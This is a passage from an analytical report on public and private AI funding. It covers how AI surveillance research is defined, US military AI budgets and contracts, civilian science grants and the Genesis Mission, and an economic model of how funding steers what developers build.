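The most serious dispute is over how to define surveillance. Software that tracks how a person walks can pick a suspect out of a crowd, but it can also help a physiotherapist treat a stroke patient. Similarly, a car needs to detect people to avoid hitting them. Of every 100 papers, 90 extract human data. If a third of those 90 were meant for medicine or road safety, a definition based on purpose would count the other 60 as surveillance.

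In the 404 Media interview, Luca Soldaini, one of the authors, answered the point about cars by saying that a self-driving car still collects images of pedestrians and passengers without their consent, and that police have asked for such footage as evidence. This is a good reason to count what a technology makes possible as well as what its designers intended. But it does not show how often the footage is reused, and the argument is weaker for a hospital scan that a patient has agreed to.

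## Military AI budgets and contracts

Military spending is better documented than surveillance spending, at least in the United States. The Defense Department publishes a budget request every year, Congress debates it publicly, and databases record many of the department's contracts. Even so, published figures for American military AI range from under $1 billion to over $90 billion, because they cover different years and stages of spending.

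Three counts of government AI spending measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) for the Brookings Institution, covers federal contracts. Stanford HAI counted both contracts and grants. *The Business of Military AI*, by Toh and Ayoub (2026) for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, examines the cost of particular programmes.

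| Count | Period | Amount | Kind of money | Defence's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, without grants | 2013 to 2024 | $4.6 billion | Obligated | 73% |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | Obligated | At least 85% (calculated below) |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023 to March 2026 | $91.8 billion | Contract ceilings | 98.9% |
| Toh and Ayoub | Various | Could pass $75 billion | Mostly ceilings and forecasts | 100% |

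### Why defence's share is 12 or 98.9 per cent

Denford and colleagues searched for contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and found 1,743 that took effect in their latest period. The Defense Department signed 1,319 of them, or 76 per cent, and these made up 98.9 per cent of the combined maximum value. The Department of Health and Human Services came second with 134 contracts, worth at most $138 million in total.

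Agencies had committed 8 per cent of the $91.8 billion, but the study describes the 98.9 per cent as defence's share of "the federal AI spend". Readers could easily mistake this for a share of money paid.

Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 are very different. They cover obligations under grants, contracts and "other transaction agreements", which free the buyer from many procurement rules and often pay for prototypes.

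| 2024 | Total | Defence's share | Defence money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | $5.05 billion | 2.2% | $0.11 billion |
| Contracts and similar agreements | $0.81 billion | 74.1% | $0.60 billion |
| All | $5.86 billion | 12% | $0.71 billion |

Most of the gap between 12 and 98.9 per cent arises because the lower figure includes grants, while Denford and colleagues searched only contracts. Civilian agencies award nearly all the grants, mainly for research. Leaving grants out of the 2024 figures raises defence's share from 12 to 74 per cent.

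Counting contract ceilings instead of obligations changes the total far more than defence's share. Civilian agencies' ceilings came to about $1.1 billion. Since an agency can't normally commit more than a contract's ceiling, defence accounts for at least $6.1 billion, or 85 per cent, of the $7.2 billion obligated.

Defence's share also depends on the period covered. In the first Brookings study, which covered October 2016 to January 2022, defence accounted for 76 per cent of contract ceilings, close to the 73 per cent in Stanford HAI's longer series. Its share rose to 95 per cent in the second study and 98.9 per cent in the third. Stanford HAI's data stop at the end of 2024, before several very large military agreements.

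Combining the two sources gives a rough estimate of defence's share of all federal AI money. If grants continued at their 2024 level, they came to about $12.6 billion over the 30 months that the latest Brookings study covers. Adding the $7.2 billion of contract obligations gives $19.8 billion. Defence accounts for $6.4 to $7.5 billion of that, or 32 to 38 per cent. The true share could well be higher, because the estimate omits secret contracts and any whose descriptions do not mention AI.

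Military AI contracts have grown, but more slowly than the published totals suggest. Obligations across all agencies rose nearly elevenfold, from $675 million in the second Brookings study to $7.2 billion in the third. But the second study covered about 20 months and the third about 30, so the monthly rate rose about sevenfold. Some of the published growth rates also don't match the dollar figures. For example, the reported rise in defence ceilings is 1,605 per cent, but an increase from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion is about 2,000 per cent.

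### A forecast that became an allocation

Toh and Ayoub wrote that spending forecasts indicated that AI-related programme costs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis "could surpass $75 billion". Five sums that follow in the same passage add up to exactly that amount, which may be how they arrived at it:

| Programme | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Dome, a planned missile shield over the United States | $25 billion | Appropriated |
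| Army headsets that overlay information on a soldier's view | $22 billion | Contract ceiling |
| Army software agreement with Palantir | $10 billion | Contract ceiling |
| Autonomous aircraft, to 2029 | About $9 billion | Planned spending |
| Cloud computing from four companies | $9 billion | Contract ceiling |

More than half of the $75 billion consists of contract ceilings, the most the government can spend under each contract. The largest dates from 2018, when the Army hired Microsoft to develop the headsets. The partnership never produced an effective prototype, and the Army has since reassigned the contract to Anduril. Of the $9 billion for cloud computing, the department had awarded about $1 billion. Congress did appropriate the money for Golden Dome, but that money also has to cover sensors and interceptors.

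The Brennan Center's summary *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), published on 12 March, cites the report but says that the department "has allocated at least some $75 billion to AI-driven programs since 2016". It thus presents a forecast of what programmes might cost as a minimum for what the department had already set aside. It does not indicate that $22 billion of the total might be the ceiling on a contract whose original product had failed.

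Both versions warn, fairly, that secret programmes missing from the count could make the true total larger, but that does not justify treating a ceiling as an allocation.

### The budget line for autonomy

The Defense Department's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Toh and Ayoub point out that this sum covers remotely operated drones and pays for much more than AI. It leaves out AI that the armed forces use elsewhere, such as software that predicts when equipment will need repair.

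The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* puts the increase at 24,070 per cent. The group took over Replicator, a programme that aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems between August 2023 and August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

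The percentage mostly reflects a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings "all unmanned efforts" under coordinated oversight for the first time. The group would also have up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion. Spread evenly, that is $10.7 billion a year, less than the department requested for autonomous systems in 2026.

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems across the department (Department of War is the Defense Department's new secondary name). This total is similar in size to the DAWG request, but it excludes defences against drones and includes programmes outside the group. If the categories match those of 2026, the department-wide request rose fourfold, which is a better comparison than the 240-fold rise in the DAWG request.

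The same document divides the $53.6 billion that makes up nearly all of the DAWG request:

| Purpose | Requested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed vehicles for air, land and sea | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| A supply network for autonomous operations | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Making autonomous systems work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutions and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

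Only the money in the fourth row is mainly for autonomy. The vehicles also contain AI, but many are too cheap to contain much. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, describes a $1 billion Army plan to buy about 340,000 small drones. That is about $2,900 each, which has to cover the frame, motors, battery and radio along with any software. If AI accounted for a tenth of the money for vehicles and drone defences, adding that tenth to the fourth row would give $7.6 billion, or 14 per cent of the request.

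### What Congress did with the request

About $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the base budget, which Congress funds through its annual spending bills. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. The acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, told reporters that the department had put one-time increases and fast-changing technology in the reconciliation request, partly because it would have more freedom over when to commit the money.

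By September 2026 the House had passed a defence authorisation bill, which sets policy and recommends funding levels, and a Senate committee had approved its own. Both backed only the $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The Senate version would also restrict the group's funds until the department delivers reports that earlier laws require. The House Appropriations Committee, whose bill would provide the money, also set the amount at $1 billion.

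In November the Senate Appropriations Committee offered the group more money. Its *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion, spread across the armed services, which would presumably bring the group's total to $4 billion. The committee objects to paying for continuing needs with one-off money. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the department had obligated only half of the money from it.

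In October, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but the Congressional Research Service counts all of the $53.6 billion as reconciliation money, so the two are probably the same request. On 23 November, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart 2026, *Coons*).

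Coons belongs to the opposition, but leading Republican appropriators had also played down the idea by the summer, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). Congress had still not agreed on a final defence budget in late November. The bills before it contained $1 billion to about $4 billion for the group, or 2 to 7 per cent of the headline figure.

### Two totals for military computing

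The US Department of Defense has requested $29.5 billion for military AI computing. The money would pay for secure data centres at several sites, equipped with graphics processors and supercomputers, according to budget papers quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The Congressional Research Service gives the same sum for this "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal".

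The Department of War, however, puts its AI Arsenal at $46.0 billion. A separate $4.2 billion line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", described in Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*, may account for part of the $16.5 billion difference. Some of the remaining $12.3 billion may be classified funding or military construction, which the Congressional Research Service excludes from its figures.

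The arsenal's funding depended entirely on reconciliation, and none of the bills that the Congressional Research Service compared in September contained money for it. The department requested $58.5 billion in total for AI and the networks that link its forces, or $12.5 billion without the arsenal.

The department wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use the computers. The full $29.5 billion would be less than Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

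### What the armed forces buy

The best-known purchase is Project Maven, which the Defense Department began in 2017 with Google, Palantir and other companies. Its software searches drone and satellite footage for people and objects of interest. According to Toh and Ayoub, it now also draws on phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors, and American forces have used it to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The Brennan Center reports that they have also used it to identify targets in Iran.

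Maven has grown from a pilot into a permanent programme with its own funding. The department planned to raise spending on the Maven Smart System, the software that commanders use, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times what it originally budgeted in 2024. The 2027 request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network that helps forces coordinate their fire.

These sums do not show how accurate the systems are. In 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank correctly about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow, according to the Brennan Center. Some target-identification spending pays for human work that might improve such results. Since 2021 the Army has spent more than $100 million on data labelling by Scale AI, whose services include marking what images contain so that software can learn from them. A rival, Enabled Intelligence,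 won a similar contract worth up to $700 million.

Command software, which overlaps with target identification, combines reports from sensors and units into one picture of a battle and helps officers decide which forces to send. The Army's agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion, covers such software. It replaced 75 existing contracts, so adding their value to the new ceiling may count some work twice. Toh and Ayoub put Palantir's defence revenue at $903 million in 2025 and Anduril's at $912 million. Together, that is about 2 per cent of the $76 billion received by Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor.

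Drones range from disposable quadcopters to uncrewed jets. The Air Force is developing jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly beside piloted fighters, and expects to spend $8.9 billion on them from 2025 to 2029. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* reports that the 2026 request included $789 million to develop these jets and $1.1 billion to buy uncrewed ships armed with missiles. Much of that money must pay for hulls, engines and airframes, but a jet that partly flies itself also needs far more capable software than a drone that a soldier steers by video.

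The US Department of Defense has most recently begun buying general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 it hired OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic to develop prototype agents, though it later had a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use. The department's GenAI.mil platform gives all of its staff access to commercial models. In a $100 million contest for software to direct drone swarms, one successful team planned to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for machines.

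Budget lines for AI miss some of these purchases. Lackey writes that commands buy most of their planning software from operations and maintenance accounts, where it competes with training and repairs for money. He works for Onebrief, which sells such software, and his article argues that Congress should create a dedicated AI fund.

### Secret budgets and other countries

Part of the American total is also secret. Defence agencies with intelligence missions can classify some or all of their AI spending, and the military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. Toh and Ayoub cite reports that unclassified money alone supported more than 800 AI projects as of 2023, and that a separate cloud contract for intelligence agencies is worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. Nobody outside government can say how much of that contract supports AI.

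European governments publish less about military AI. Stanford HAI counts $3.7 billion of public AI contracts in European countries from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. These are award values, which for long-term purchasing agreements are typically the most that can be spent. The data sort buyers into groups such as health and education, but the largest group, with 63 per cent of the 2024 money, is "government, national agency or public authority", which could include defence ministries as well as tax offices. European governments can also keep sensitive defence contracts out of the public notices used for such counts.

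China's published defence budget has no line for AI. The best-known outside estimate comes from *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It used 343 AI-related equipment contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020 to estimate that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That is over twice the $0.6 billion that Stanford HAI found in American defence contracts for 2024, but it does not show that China spends more, because the Georgetown report counted equipment such as autonomous vehicles, while Stanford HAI looked for American awards that mention AI. The Chinese estimate also predates ChatGPT, and the contracts that military units publish are unlikely to include their most secret projects.

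A large drone budget may include little spending on AI. In March 2025, for example, Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year for more than 110 billion hryvnias (about $2.6 billion), or about $590 each. A human pilot guides most drones of this type through a video link. Software that keeps a drone on target after jamming cuts the link can be valuable, but it would be a small part of such a budget.

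Ukraine's accounts also leave out AI that its allies pay for. The United States paid to develop Maven, which helped to identify targets there. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill includes another $750 million for Ukraine under security cooperation but gives no figure for AI. American start-ups have also sent autonomous drones, but Toh and Ayoub report that these made errors, were hard to repair and failed under fairly basic jamming, so Ukrainian forces made only limited use of them.

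## Money for AI in civilian science

Defence agencies sign most of the American government's AI contracts, but civilian agencies award nearly all of its AI grants, mainly for research. Totals for "AI in science" often combine three activities. Computer scientists research AI itself, such as ways to train a model on less data. Researchers in other fields use AI as a tool, for instance to pick out galaxies in telescope images. Companies sell AI products, such as software that drafts doctors' letters, to hospitals and drug makers.

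The telescope project is AI for science in the strict sense. The work on training methods could help astronomers or advertisers, or it could help no one. The letter-writing software is routine office work. Some projects belong in more than one group. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, was both new AI research and a tool for biologists.

### American research grants

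US federal agencies committed $15.9 billion to AI-related grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. They committed almost a third of that, $5.05 billion, in 2024. The cumulative figures imply about $0.7 billion for 2020, so the yearly total rose roughly sevenfold in four years.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Health and Human Services each supplied roughly 40 per cent of the money in 2024. The NSF funds basic research in most fields outside medicine, and the health department includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The NSF was consistently the largest source until the health department's share began to rise steeply in 2020.

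The rise suggests that AI was spreading from computer science into medicine, but it may exaggerate the change, because medical researchers had more reason to mention AI in their proposals once it became fashionable. Most of the 22,364 awards were small. The median was $304,000, but a minority of large awards raised the average to $710,000.

### The official AI research budget

Agencies also report their spending plans for AI research, which the National Science and Technology Council collects in its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The figures in the table, in millions of dollars, combine programmes devoted to AI with the AI part of other computing programmes. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are the amounts Congress allowed agencies to commit, and those for 2026 are what the president requested.

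| Agency | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| National Science Foundation | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Energy, without nuclear weapons work | 408 | 560 | 449 |
| Defence | 806 | 855 | 636 |
| All others | 603 | 622 | 473 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The request would have cut the total by a third. The two main civilian funders would have lost just over 40 per cent each, and defence about a quarter. The council says the figures are lower partly because of a search for savings and partly because requests tend to be lower than what agencies eventually invest.

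The budget also allows a rough comparison between spending on AI research and spending on its use elsewhere. Programmes with another main subject, such as managing large datasets, accounted for 77 per cent of the NIH's AI money for 2024 and 33 per cent of the NSF's. But the split is between kinds of computing programme, so it doesn't show how much AI a cancer laboratory or an observatory uses.

### What Congress did with the requests

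Congress rejected most of the president's proposed cuts to the science agencies. He requested $3.9 billion for the NSF in 2026, and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. For the NIH, he requested $27 to $30 billion, and Congress provided about $47.5 billion. The $517 million for AI research at the NSF was part of the president's request, which was less than half the size of the NSF budget Congress passed.

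For 2027 the president again asked for about $4 billion for the NSF. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give it $8.8 billion. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) contrasts the Senate's modest increases with the House's approach. Congress had not settled the final amounts by late November, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026).

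An appropriation does not guarantee that researchers get the money. In July 2026 members of Congress asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been held up. He said he wasn't aware of the details, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, shows the clearest shift towards AI. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the department's AI funding at $889 million for 2026 and requests $1.97 billion for 2027. Over the same period, the budget of its Office of Science would fall by $1.1 billion, or 13 per cent, according to the DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

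All of the increase in AI funding comes from $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum. Without it, the AI request falls to $769 million, less than in 2026. Government Executive (2026) reports that the new money would help support seven AI supercomputers. The request would also cut mathematics and computing research, according to the American Institute of Physics. Scientists could therefore have more supercomputers but less money for the people who work out how to use them.

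The department's AI total is also too broad to use as a figure for civilian science. The 2027 request includes $225 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons, and the cost of commercial AI tools for the department's staff. The total for 2025 was $769 million, while the National Science and Technology Council's figures for the department add up to $646 million.

### The Genesis Mission

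Much of the department's AI work now comes under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. Its aim is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies, including research awards, datasets and facilities.

The $5 billion has been promised, but much of it is probably not new money. Kratsios told Congress that it would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal funding for research would fall in 2027. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* found that the Energy Department's early funding for the mission came mostly from its regular budget and covered some work the Office of Science was already supporting. The rest came from a 2025 budget law,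 which provided $150 million for civilian science and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency.

In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who leads the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Renaming an existing AI project takes no money from other researchers, but reserving part of a shrinking budget for AI leaves less for them, even if no official moves money out of an existing grant.

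The known awards total much less than $5 billion. The Energy Department announced $320 million in December 2025, largely for national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). It then offered another $294 million to teams of researchers. In October 2026 it announced $159 million for larger projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The total is about $614 million if the October awards came out of the $294 million, and $773 million if they did not. The department reports 297 projects in total for the first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

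Some of the mission is military. Three of the White House's 18 challenges concern nuclear weapons or deterrence, and one of these also covers conventional weapons. Skinner reports for SSTI, an organisation that promotes innovation policy, that the Defense Department said it was on track to commit more than $200 million in 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027. If those sums are part of the $5 billion, defence is paying for about 30 per cent of it. Some of the defence money will pay for work with civilian uses, such as a computing centre for biosecurity, so the share for weapons is probably lower.

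### Europe, Britain and China

Comparable figures for other countries are hard to find. Stanford HAI leaves European grants out of its count because no consistent records exist. Its total for European public contracts therefore can't be compared with the $15.9 billion in American grants.

The European Commission published a strategy for AI in science in October 2025, with a target of doubling AI funding in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, to more than €3 billion a year. The funding covers all kinds of AI research as well as the use of AI in other sciences.

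| Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, all AI research in Horizon Europe | Over €3 billion a year | Target |
| EU, computing for scientists | €600 million | Promised |
| UK, AI for Science Strategy, November 2025 | Up to £137 million | Promised |
| UK, Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol | £225 million | Project budget; in operation since 2025 |
| China, "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | None given | Policy without a budget |

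The EU's computing money comes from Horizon Europe, so adding the first two rows could count some of it twice.

China's plan lists science first among the fields that should adopt AI, but it does not set aside a sum for it. The estimate for the state's guidance funds doesn't show how much went to scientific work either. China may well spend more on AI for science than the EU or Britain, but the published figures are too incomplete to tell.

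### Companies and philanthropists

Start-ups in medicine, drugs and biotech raised $27.2 billion in 2025, as the breakdown by field showed, but much of that paid for products rather than research. A narrower group of companies exists mainly to make discoveries with AI. Investors have promised some of them large sums:

- Xaira Therapeutics, which designs drugs, started in April 2024 with more than $1 billion in commitments.
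- Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, raised $600 million in March 2025.
- Periodic Labs, which is building automated laboratories for materials research, raised $300 million in September 2025.

These companies can spend the money on ordinary chemistry, clinical trials and rent as well as on AI. A drug company may use AI only to choose which molecules to test, then spend far more on testing them.

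Partnerships with established drug makers have even larger headline values. In January 2024 Isomorphic announced deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth nearly $3 billion. The two companies agreed to pay $82.5 million up front, less than 3 per cent of the total. The rest depends on the drugs passing milestones, and most candidate drugs fail, so the headline value is more like a maximum than an expected payment.

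Spending on science teams inside the large AI companies is harder to measure. Alphabet does not publish a budget for AlphaFold or for Google DeepMind's work on weather and materials. OpenAI and Anthropic also have scientific programmes, but neither fully discloses their cost.

Philanthropists can support research that neither investors nor governments want to fund. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy pledged $148 million in 2022 for young scientists who use AI. Biohub, the research organisation that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded, said in 2025 that it expected to operate on about $1 billion a year. That would be more than the NSF's reported AI research budget for 2025, though Biohub also pays for microscopes and laboratory biology.

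Some projects combine public and private money. NSF is providing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for open AI models that scientists can use and modify. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI is leading the work. The combined $152 million is slightly less than OpenAI's estimated spending on research computing in an average week of 2025.

### Counting a $1 million grant

Suppose an agency grants a university $1 million, paid in equal parts over four years, to study how a soil fungus helps wheat survive drought. Fieldwork, greenhouses and laboratory staff cost $850,000. The other $150,000 pays for a programmer and rented computers to train a model that recognises the fungus in microscope images.

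A keyword search can count a project's whole $1 million as AI funding if the summary mentions machine learning once, but it misses the project if the summary says "automated image analysis" instead. Stanford HAI counts only the money committed after AI first appears in an award's records. That method would count $500,000 if the team added the image model halfway through and the agency committed each year's money separately. An auditor with access to the accounts would find $150,000 of AI spending. Someone interested only in research on AI itself would count nothing, because the team used a standard technique.

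The team also gets help that doesn't appear in any grant record. It uses a free chatbot to write code and looks up the fungus's proteins in AlphaFold's free database. If similar services would have cost $40,000, the project used AI resources worth $190,000. The developers covered the extra $40,000. It appears in their accounts as computing or salaries, which outsiders may not be able to see.

Grant counts also miss earlier work that made the AI possible. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories, many of them publicly funded, had worked out over decades. Few of those laboratories could have described their work as AI.

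Counting whole grants appears to make a large difference. Stanford HAI's total and percentages imply about $2 billion in AI-related grants from the NSF in 2024, almost two and a half times the $825 million that the agency reported for AI research. The Association of American Universities puts the NSF's AI spending at $700 million a year. The gap is smaller for the health department, at roughly $2 billion against an official $1.5 billion. The gaps may also have other causes, since the official budget covers only computing research and Stanford HAI may treat multi-year grants differently.

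### Computing for academic researchers

According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI identified for 2025, universities produced one alone, and the two collaborated on another five. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, partly for their performance and citations, so it might leave out a modest model that transformed the study of coral reefs. But the count does show that it is mostly companies that can afford to build the largest systems.

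Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity as equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia processor that researchers use as a standard unit. At the earlier example price of $2 an hour, all $5.05 billion of American AI grants for 2024 would be enough to rent about 288,000 H100s for a year, or 1.7 per cent of that capacity, but most grant money has to pay for people and experiments. OpenAI spent more on research computing in 2025 than all the 2024 grants were worth.

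Individual researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Training a specialised model on 64 processors for four months would cost about $369,000 at that price. This is more than the entire median AI-related grant, and the first attempt might fail.

Public programmes reduce the gap. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot gives American researchers access to computers, cloud services and data, as NSF explains. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 processors of a similar class to the H100. Both are valuable to a university team, but many teams have to share them.

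Research also requires people, and a scholar at the University of North Carolina told Tech Policy Press that their computer science department had limited recruitment to three graduate researchers. The outlet's article *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* presents this as an early sign that spending cuts are slowing progress. But the limit began in 2024, before the current administration took office, so the administration's cuts can't have been the original cause.

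The shortage matters most for research with no commercial buyer. A drug company will pay for a model that predicts how a molecule attaches to a cancer protein, but few customers would pay for a model of how soil fungi spread or how galaxies form, even if it answered an important question.

Such research can still benefit from commercial AI. General models cost much less to use than to train, and they have already produced major results in mathematics, where theorems can seldom be sold. Many scientific models also need only a few processors. But a general model cannot supply soil samples that nobody has collected, and companies have little reason to pay for collecting them. Research agencies and philanthropists have to pay instead, and the American agencies are under pressure to spend more of their money on AI.

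Researchers who rely on a company's model also have little control over it. The company can raise the price or withdraw the version they used, which makes it hard for others to repeat their work. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so even a university with enough processors would have trouble rebuilding most of them.

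## How funding steers what developers build

A biologist who wants a model of how soil fungi spread has to find a grant, while an advertiser who wants better ad placement can offer to pay for it. Directed technical change, the economic theory of how such differences affect invention, predicts which uses of AI will attract researchers, but the evidence for this prediction is uneven.

### Two uses competing for the same researchers

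In *Directed Technical Change*, Daron Acemoglu (2002) identified two forces that determine which workers, or other resources, new technology will help. The price effect encourages inventors to help scarce workers, because what those workers produce is expensive, while the market-size effect favours plentiful workers, because more people can use the invention.

In his model, an innovation is worth this much to the company that owns it:

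value = (β ÷ r) × p^(1/β) × L

- p is the price of the goods or services that workers produce with the innovation.
- L is the market size, meaning the number of workers who can use the innovation.
- β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of revenue from those goods or services that goes to the workers, and the rest pays for machines or, in this case, AI.
- r is the interest rate, which converts future profits into a value today.

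Price has an exponent because it affects how much technology employers buy per worker. If β is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so when the price of a service doubles, employers buy four times as much AI per worker and the AI seller's profit also rises fourfold. Doubling the number of workers only doubles the profit.

Suppose researchers could improve either ad placement or the diagnosis of crop diseases, with equal chances of success. β is 0.5 and the interest rate is the same for both uses, so only price and market size affect the comparison.

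| | Ad placement | Crop diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the service (p) | 2 | 3 |
| Price squared | 4 | 9 |
| Workers who could use the innovation (L) | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Relative value of the innovation | 400,000 | 270,000 |

An advertising company can outbid a farming company for the researchers because the advertising innovation is worth 48 per cent more, even though crop diagnosis has the higher price. If the price of a diagnosis rose from 3 to 4, the crop diagnosis innovation would be worth 480,000 and the researchers would switch to it. Better tools should also lower the price of ad placement by making it more plentiful, and the researchers would switch if that price fell by more than 18 per cent.

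When one kind of worker becomes more common, the price and market-size effects work in opposite directions. The market-size effect outweighs the price effect if other workers produce close substitutes, because the price of the more common workers' output then falls only a little. Acemoglu used this result to explain why new technology kept favouring university graduates even as their numbers grew.

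The example assumes that each innovation has one use. An improvement to a general model that helped both groups equally would be worth up to 670,000, more than either specialised innovation. This gives investors one reason to prefer general models, even if they have no interest in any particular use.

### Private returns and social value

The formula counts only what the seller can earn. Suppose the diagnosis tool also stops diseases from spreading to neighbouring farms, a benefit worth 200,000 that those farms don't pay for. Its value to society is then 470,000. Suppose also that a quarter of the advertising tool's value comes from moving sales from one shop to another. The first shop's loss cancels the second's gain, so the tool's value to society is only 300,000. The researchers would do more good in farming but would still earn more in advertising.

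The standard reply is that buyers know things that critics and grant committees don't. A farmer who refuses to buy a diagnosis tool may have found that it fails on muddy leaves, and buyers risk their own money. Advertising also pays for search engines and social networks that people use for free, so counting only the shops' gains and losses leaves out the benefit to those users.

This is a good argument when buyers can afford what they need and bear the consequences of their choices. It is weaker for a poor farmer, who has less to spend than a shop does, even though his harvest may matter more to him than a sale matters to the shop. It is weaker still for surveillance, because the people being watched are not the customers and cannot refuse the product.

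### Police footage and facial recognition software

Funders also affect what companies build by supplying resources other than money, such as data. Companies train facial recognition software on images of faces, and Chinese police have enormous numbers of these images. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether companies that gained access to them through police contracts later developed more software for other customers.

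The researchers could not see what footage each company received, so they used the number of cameras as a substitute. They called a company's first public security contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) with more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They then compared how many new software products the two groups of companies registered with China's industry ministry before and after their contracts.

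| Software for | Extra products after a data-rich contract, over three years | Increase relative to the level before the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial customers | 1.9 | 20.2% |
| Government | 2.9 | 51.9% |

Output of commercial products rose more among companies with data-rich contracts than among those with data-scarce contracts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Companies with data-scarce contracts increased their output by about 5.8 commercial products over the three years. Roughly three-quarters of the increase among companies with data-rich contracts therefore did not come from the extra data. Money, experience and reputation could all have contributed to that part.

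The extra commercial software could have come from better companies rather than more footage, but the researchers' checks make that less likely. Companies with data-rich contracts were on average two and a half years older and had already produced more software. They also had more capital, at $35 million against $20 million, although a footnote in the same paper gives figures that show the opposite. Yet the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts, and the result changed little when the researchers allowed for age, capital and earlier output. It also held when they allowed for the contract's value and the prefecture's wealth, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai or companies working in their home province.

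Mislabelled products could also have distorted the result. The researchers used a neural network to sort products by intended customer, and its median accuracy was only 72 per cent. If it mistook some police software for commercial software, the study could show a spillover that never happened. But it would have had to mislabel about 40 per cent of all the extra products to account for the whole result, and stricter labelling rules did not change the result. A more basic limitation is that the study counts products, so a minor program for a shop's entrance counts as much as a major advance.

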